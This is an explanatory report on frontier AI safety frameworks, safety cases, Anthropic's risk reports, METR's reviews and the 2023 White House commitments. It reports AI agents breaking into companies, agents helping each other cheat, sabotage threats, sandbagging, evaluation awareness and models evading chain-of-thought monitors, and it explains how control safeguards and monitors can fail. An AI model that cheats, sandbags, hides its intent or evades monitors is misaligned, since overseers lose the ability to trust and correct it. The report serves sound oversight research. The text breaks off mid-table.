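METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version that set up its Safety Advisory Group, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. These three were still the only detailed policies when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first compared them in August 2024.

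METR's latest edition, dated 9 December 2025, covers twelve companies. The newcomers are Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR identifies nine common elements and counts how many policies contain each:

| Element | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
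| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

The policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, the levels at which a test result would call for stronger safeguards. Five of the twelve policies did not commit to bringing out a model's full ability in testing, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. The count records only whether a policy includes an element, so a firm rule and a vague intention count equally. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a stricter standard, scoring companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

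The policies also change quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.4, issued in July, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

### Five frameworks compared

All five companies in the table below have replaced or added to their frameworks since METR's last count. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU, and explained that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The same month, Meta announced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its first framework, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dates from 30 June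 and follows a version from December 2025.

An asterisk marks an entry based on a 2025 version that the company has since updated.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement. The 2026 addition includes manipulation and loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; misalignment and AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control* |
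| Threshold wording | Significant help to people with basic training; at a higher level, replacing scarce experts | "High": meaningful help to novices. "Critical": help for experts with a new threat, or a model that does the work itself | Help to groups with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm* | Risk levels, including "high" and "moderate or lower" | Numerical thresholds* |
| When to test | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable models | When a new or updated system could plausibly reach a threshold | Throughout a model's life | Before release, with and without safeguards | No set times* |
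| Weight security | Existing controls; stronger ones recommended for the whole industry | Controls during development of a "High" model | Numbered levels, including a new Level 2+ | Restricted access to high-risk models* | Protection against thieves not backed by a state* |
| Internal use | Risk Reports include some internal models | "Critical" models need safeguards during development | Safety reviews for some large-scale internal use* | Development stops if the company can't reduce a critical risk* | No conditions for halting development* |
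| External review | Required in narrow cases or at the trust's request | Input from external experts | "Where required or appropriate" | Some outside oversight intended* | Some outside oversight intended* |
| Who can decide or override | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | Company leadership, on the advisory group's advice; the board can reverse it | Internal governance bodies* | A leadership team* | Staff responsible for each risk* |

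A model could cross a threshold at one company that another company doesn't have, and hacking is the clearest example. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule, so the company would have to rely on its other safety procedures for a model with the same skills.

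Internal use matters because a company's staff and agents work with its strongest models before the public does, and the break-in at Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. The 2026 version added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, alongside the "critical" ones. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this change and the higher security standard as welcome, but the new governance section as thin and the whole framework as still reliant on internal judgement.

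### Anthropic's decisions on biology

Anthropic's approach to biological risk is an example of these steps. In 2025 its policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the higher one if it could substantially help a state weapons programme of moderate means. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that each set of required safeguards had a number, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

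In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards required at the lower threshold, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. But Anthropic also controlled what the safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, widened an exemption in the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

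By September 2026, Anthropic was no longer applying the lower threshold only as a precaution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this threshold.

The decision affects who can use the model and for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company sells in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking. Organisations that want Mythos, such as for biomedical research, must apply and pass a check. A threshold can therefore limit dangerous uses without keeping the whole model off the market.

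In October Anthropic reported on an automated system it had built to search for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. It compared the system with the rewards programmes it ran for outsiders between 20 April and 11 September. The goal was for the system to match or beat all the participants combined, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal almost three months early. This is useful evidence that Anthropic's testing has improved. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, and finding more jailbreaks doesn't show how many remain.

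The higher threshold has been harder to apply, and on 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed its definition "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). A model now meets the threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to creating a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, the team could design and use a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

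This wording is more specific than the 2025 version, which makes it easier to argue about. It took effect two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a model the company found harder to judge than earlier ones. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the definition to suit the model. But Anthropic wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and made the decision, so readers largely have to trust that it acted in good faith.

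Anthropic has since also placed Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold, "with some uncertainty", and Mythos 5.2 as well. Plans made with Mythos 5.2 received low feasibility scores, which support the decision on that model, and Mowshowitz agrees with it.

Crossing the higher threshold would also commit Anthropic to less than the threshold's name suggests. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on them. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat. That would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level that should withstand most operations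 by leading state hackers. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

### Vague thresholds, company-run tests and time pressure

More precise thresholds would still require judgement. Anthropic's most exact threshold is the one for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI systems by nine, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81.

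In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Small differences in how the two sides measured progress could have changed whether the factor was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

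On 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 placed the model below the research threshold, though with uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Acting on a forecast also makes sense when the evidence lags behind the research. But Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts, so outsiders can't check the decision.

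Changes to the thresholds make it harder to compare decisions over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions, adopted since the previous report, of the research threshold and the higher biology threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Outside testers have only partly made up for the companies' control of the evidence. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. It ran a few tests of its own but based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic took no part in the first draft but could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR was not paid, which removes one reason to please Anthropic, but it still needs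 the company's consent to see the models.

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he leads, has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. This access could let them see how staff choose and interpret the tests, which a short visit can't reveal.

Release dates also limit the time available for testing. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways to improve a model's answers, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid "rushed elicitation". The longer interval gives staff more time for each round but also lets a model improve for longer between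 rounds.

A company can make its safeguards stricter in order to release a model sooner. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set its filters conservatively so that it could release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly". Questions that triggered the filters, including some harmless ones, went to an older model, so the early release meant weaker answers for some users. The filters were active in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A company can also delay releases to allow more time for safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up.

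### The case for flexibility

Companies argue that they can't write precise rules for systems nobody has built yet. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out processes that allow the company to add better tests as researchers develop them, and Microsoft expects to revise the document significantly. A rule tied to a particular benchmark could become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks on it.

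Anthropic's first policy required more evidence than the science could provide. It called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in a model's scale. The company later admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence and that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish it. Staff had used observations and rough predictions instead.

The companies also cite competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a reason not to bind one company to a standard its rivals ignore, but it doesn't justify a company being vague about its tests or the reasons for its decisions, since being specific about them wouldn't force it to stop.

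Before each round of testing, a company could name the results that would change its decision, while remaining free to improve its tests. If it got those results, it could still overrule them, but it would have to explain why in public. The science is often too weak to support a single cut-off, as the biology tests show, but a company could still specify which combination of results would worry it.

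Anthropic has expressed doubts about how much now rests on judgement. In February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, it wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Its current policy proposes that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

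## How a safety case argues that a model is safe enough

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a decision that a model is safe enough, so outsiders can check it. It contains a claim about a particular system in a particular use, the evidence for the claim, an argument connecting the two, and the assumptions the argument depends on.

Suppose an engineer claims that a new pump won't flood a hospital's basement. The evidence is that the pump's shut-off valve worked in all 500 trials. The argument is that the basement can flood only if the valve fails, which assumes that no other pipe runs through the room. An inspector who finds a second pipe can reject the case even if all the trial results are correct. The trial results alone would not have revealed the problem.

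### Origins in hazardous industries

Safety regulation used to consist mostly of rules, which inspectors checked one by one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) traces the alternative, the safety case, to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. A company could follow every rule and still miss a danger that no rule mentioned. A safety case requires the company to look for the dangers itself and convince a regulator that it has dealt with them.

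Britain's nuclear industry was among the first to use safety cases. Offshore oil followed after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the method has since spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use it.

The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Critics of safety cases call this false assurance, because the author starts from the conclusion and a long document makes it look better supported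 than it is.

As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest that someone else write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. They also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after approving it and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

### The move into AI

Before 2024, several proposals asked AI developers for evidence of safety without specifying what would count. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues tried to specify it. Under their proposal, a developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a set limit, such as 0.1%, for a fixed period of use. The developer needs a new assessment to use the system for longer.

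The developer begins by describing the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the models, and the setting in which it will run. It then replaces the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model weights leaving the developer's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, splits the system into small parts, such as one agent and the program that monitors it, and estimates the risk from each part alone. Finally, it looks for harm that the parts could cause together, a step that is easy to neglect. An analysis of one agent at a time could well have missed the message boards on which OpenAI's agents helped each other cheat.

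The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), helped develop templates for safety cases. One from November 2024 is for arguing that a model isn't good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer lists the ways attackers could use the model, chooses test tasks to represent them, specifies the test conditions and adds the results. Another, from January 2025, sketches a case that an agent couldn't get past the developer's controls even if it tried to do harm. Developers could adapt the templates but weren't required to use them.

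A safety case is harder to make for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft. An aircraft's designers know roughly what it will do each day, whereas a chatbot's developer often has to account for a product that millions of people can use for almost anything.

### The main lines of argument

The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no one supervising it. This argument depends only on what the model can do, not on what it tends to do. It no longer holds once a model is capable enough to cause the harm, and the capability thresholds in a safety framework are partly meant to detect when that happens.

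In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause harm and claims that safeguards would stop it. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, the developer assumes that some models and users will try the best strategy available to them, and a red team then attacks the safeguards. Several safeguards can be much stronger than one. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only 1% of attempts get past both, but if the same attempts get past both, the figure is 10%.

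The third line of argument is that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause the harm but reliably won't. Developers support this by testing its behaviour in many situations, but tests can miss dangerous behaviour for two reasons. First, use differs from testing. For example, users together may put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. Second, some failures are too rare for tests to catch reliably. If one request in a million triggers dangerous behaviour, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, but a service with 100 million requests a day would encounter it about 100 times daily.

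Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control arguments and then on trustworthiness arguments as models improve. They suggest that people might eventually have to defer to AI advisers about whether other AI systems are safe, which would first require evidence that the advisers deserve trust. They rated 16 example arguments on practicality, how much confidence each could provide and whether each would work for much stronger models, and none got full marks on all three.

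### A small worked example

Imagine that a company wants its staff to use a new model for six months. It claims that the model can't copy its own weights to an outside computer in that time. An inability case, simplified from the structure that Clymer and colleagues describe, could have five supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The testers know the main routes out | A red team searched for a month | The model finds another route |
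| The test tasks are no harder than the real routes | Engineers compared them with the company's network | The real network has a weakness that the test copy lacks |
| The model almost never completes the tasks | It failed in all 300 attempts | The attempts were too similar |
| The testers brought out its full ability | Training it on worked solutions didn't help | The model held back |
| It won't gain the ability within six months | The company will retest it every month | New software tools make it more capable between tests |

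As with attempts to break a safeguard, 300 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. This limit is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equals 5%. More generally, *n* trials without a success give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

A limit of 1% isn't reassuring if the model gets 10,000 opportunities in six months. To keep the chance of even one escape below 0.1%, the rate would have to be below about one in ten million. To show that by testing alone, the company would need roughly 30 million trials without an escape. In practice it would need some other reason for confidence, such as evidence that every escape route requires a skill the model lacks.

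The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, that they resemble the opportunities the model will have in use, and that the testers notice every success. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten tasks, and the model either always succeeds or always fails at each task. The attempts would then amount to only ten trials, and the upper limit would rise to 26%. If the scoring program missed half of all successes, the limit for 300 independent attempts would double to 2%.

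The case holds only if all five supporting claims are true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To reach 95% overall, each claim would need about a 99% chance of being true.

Independence matters less here than in the trials. The chance that all five claims hold is 75% if no two are ever wrong together, and rises to at most 95% if they tend to be wrong together. The result depends much more on the 95% figures themselves. Nobody can calculate the chance that a red team has found all the main routes, so that number would be a guess. Even the 95% limit from the 300 trials describes how often the method would mislead, not the probability that the model is safe. If the argument needs a sixth claim that nobody thought of, the calculation leaves it out.

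The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument has a flaw, in which case the model may or may not be able to escape.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest that the leading developers have come to publishing a full safety case. In the first, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether models the company had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that helped cause a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Two colleagues reviewed the report internally. METR reviewed it externally and notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic shared unredacted drafts.

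In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the evidence on Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a long, reliable and hidden effort, but less about harm from a single action. The report also applied only to models that met certain conditions. Opus 4.1 met them, but the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the report didn't cover some of Anthropic's models even when it was published.

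In February 2026 Anthropic published its first regular Risk Report, which mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

Sabotage here is when a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic examined eight ways a model could do this, including doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and influencing government decisions. It gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%.

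Anthropic's method differs in two ways from the one Clymer and colleagues proposed. First, its overall ratings are words rather than probabilities, so readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Second, Anthropic argued that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because staying in business lets it do useful things. A strict safety case has to show that the risk is acceptably small, whatever the benefits.

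METR criticised both arguments it reviewed that spring. In March, METR (2026) examined a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and objected mainly that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the evidence of good behaviour. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Both times, Anthropic prepared changes and METR wrote a second review. Outside criticism therefore improved the documents, but this doesn't show that it changed any decision about a model.

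### The case for "low" risk in August 2026

The August report was the first after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". That section of the report deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an apparently more powerful internal system that Anthropic didn't plan to release.

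Anthropic based the rating on eight claims, most of which fit one of the standard lines of argument:

| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Line of argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly | Inability |
| 2. Known misalignment has low expected harm | Trustworthiness |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't detected, is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
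| 4. Undetected misalignment that appears only in some situations has low expected harm | Trustworthiness |
| 5. Safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Control |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Control |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats | Completeness of the case |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | A separate threat |

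In February, Anthropic's case rested partly on finding no dangerous, consistent goals in Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic knew of some misalignment and had to argue, in Claim 2, that it would do little harm.

Claim 3 combines four arguments, each weaker than the conclusion. Anthropic considers this sort of misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its tests of the new ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" based on either experience with training that researchers designed adversarially or a review of how it trained these particular models. Anthropic argues that the four together make it "very unlikely".

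Weak arguments can add up in this way if they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that each argument rests on evidence three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1.2%. If all four depended on the same observation, they would count as one, and the chance would be 25%. Evidence from earlier models may not be independent, because if Anthropic's tests can miss a flaw in the new model, they could have missed it in the old ones too.

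Claims 5 and 6 depend on how quickly safeguards act. Much of the monitoring Anthropic describes reviews records after the model has acted. That can limit reversible damage, but preventing irreversible harm requires blocking the action first, such as by isolating the model or having someone approve its code. Anthropic argues separately for the two cases.

Anthropic also asked Claude to review the risk assessment and included the result. This is a small step towards deferring to AI advisers. Such a review may catch errors, but it is weak evidence that Claude models are trustworthy, since that is what the report was meant to establish.

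### METR's review of October 2026

METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. METR called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor edits and improved part of its methodology but changed none of its conclusions.

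METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But METR reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the training meant to align them. Of the eight claims, it therefore relied most on the first. A model that can break into a company, as Mythos 5 had done, may still be unable to carry out the long, hidden effort that many routes to catastrophe would require.

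Jurkovic and colleagues were much harsher about the quality of the case. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is more damaging, because if Anthropic would probably have written a similar report about a more dangerous model, the report gives little reason to believe that this model is safe, even if its conclusion is true.

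The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which undermines the claims about safeguards. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, so the outside review added information as well as a second opinion.

Other disclosures support the same conclusion. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, lists sections about mistakes in Anthropic's training and security. One concerns agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and another concerns training that exposed a model's chain of thought to grading. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes the reasoning worse evidence of how the model reached its decision.

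METR's agreement on the level of risk therefore deserves only moderate weight. The reviewers knew the subject and were free to disagree, and they did on other points. But they ran no tests of their own for this review, and they relied on the argument that will weaken first as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, so a conclusion about the models of July 2026 may not hold for the next generation.

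### More access and less publication

Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for the study. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

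That is a legitimate concern, especially for readers who think AI is already advancing too quickly. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is better than omitting evidence without saying so. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts, who can't check it, might have read it differently. METR could publish everything it wrote in the October review, though it had seen little. It saw far more in the November study but could publish much less of the evidence.

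Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside checking has a more basic problem, which is that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A nuclear inspector can compare a safety case with decades of experience of how metal cracks and pumps fail, but an AI auditor has to judge the argument and the methods behind it at the same time. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public so that researchers can work out what good standards would be. Careful private review is still useful, but it isn't enough on its own to develop those standards.

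### When a model notices the test

Most of the evidence in these cases comes from tests, which are a good guide only if the model acts as it would in real use. A model with evaluation awareness recognises or suspects that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The problem therefore affects inability arguments as well as arguments from trustworthiness.

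Suppose a model behaves well in 300 tests, but it recognises 90% of them as tests and would misbehave only when it thinks the situation is real. Only the other 30 tests are informative, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to nearly 10%. If the model recognises every test, its clean record sets no upper limit.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also thinks it is safe to assume that later versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

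That last prediction goes further than the evidence. Signs that the model knew it was being tested don't establish that it behaved differently as a result. Researchers could check this by comparing its behaviour on tests it recognises and tests it doesn't. But the visible signs may also understate the problem. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. OpenAI had already conceded the main point about the earlier model when, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

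Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the summer's break-ins, Claude models treated real companies as part of an exercise. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will act more carefully outside a test, even if the model can usually tell the difference.

If tests of behaviour are unreliable, a developer can rely more on control, since good monitoring should catch even a dishonest model. But OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

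Researchers can test their methods for finding flaws by deliberately training a model with a hidden flaw and seeing whether the methods find it. Anthropic has used exercises with such models, known as model organisms, in its risk reports. A success shows that the methods work on a flaw somebody knew how to create. But a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may look quite different, and a more capable model may hide it better.

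## The 2023 White House commitments and how far they were kept

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their first joint promises to the White House on 21 July 2023, before any of them had published a safety framework. Their eight commitments appear in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not among the known signatories, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

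In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking.
2. Share information about risks, including attempts to get around safeguards, with one another, governments and researchers.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff.
4. Help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems.
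5. Develop ways to show that audio or images came from AI, such as watermarks.
6. Publish what their systems can and can't do, and what people should and shouldn't use them for.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first seven companies' promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, while the September group's applied only to models more powerful than each company's own best. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

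Outsiders can check some of the commitments, such as whether a company publishes a system card, pays people who report flaws or labels its images. Testing is harder to judge. The full text lists dangers that need "significant attention", including a model's ability to copy itself. A reader can compare that list with the tests a company describes, but can't tell how hard the testers tried. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how companies secure model weights or exchange information privately. The research promises are so broad that no one could show a company had broken them, because a company that promises to "protect children", without saying from what or how, can point to almost any project.

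Vague wording also made the more visible promises easy to keep. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Transformer's review after one year, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. A company arguably complied by rewarding people who reported flaws, even if its programme excluded many problems with the models themselves. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

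### How the companies were scored

The most thorough assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. It split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage of the White House text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage described, and zero otherwise.

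Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected system cards, policies, blog posts and research papers, then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, which is generous. About half of the final marks were ones and half were zeros, so two people guessing at those rates would have agreed about half the time. The scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Because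 of this disagreement, small differences between companies, such as OpenAI's one-mark lead over Anthropic, don't mean much.

### The scores

These are the scores in the published paper:

| Signed | Companies | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
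| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average, according to the results section of the published paper. The abstract gives 54% and the publisher's web page gives 52%, but 53.3% is the best figure because it matches the individual marks in the longer version, which total 256 out of 480. Those marks put Palantir at 47% and Scale AI at 40%, while the published text gives 37% for each. Using 37% for both companies would lower the overall average to 52.5%.

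Early signatories scored higher than later ones, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial with novices, scored higher than non-members. The Forum's six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. About five percentage points of that gap come from the scoring method, which gave companies marks for information sharing just for being members. The rest could reflect better practices, more staff to write about them, or both.

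The results also vary widely by commitment:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests covering all the listed dangers |
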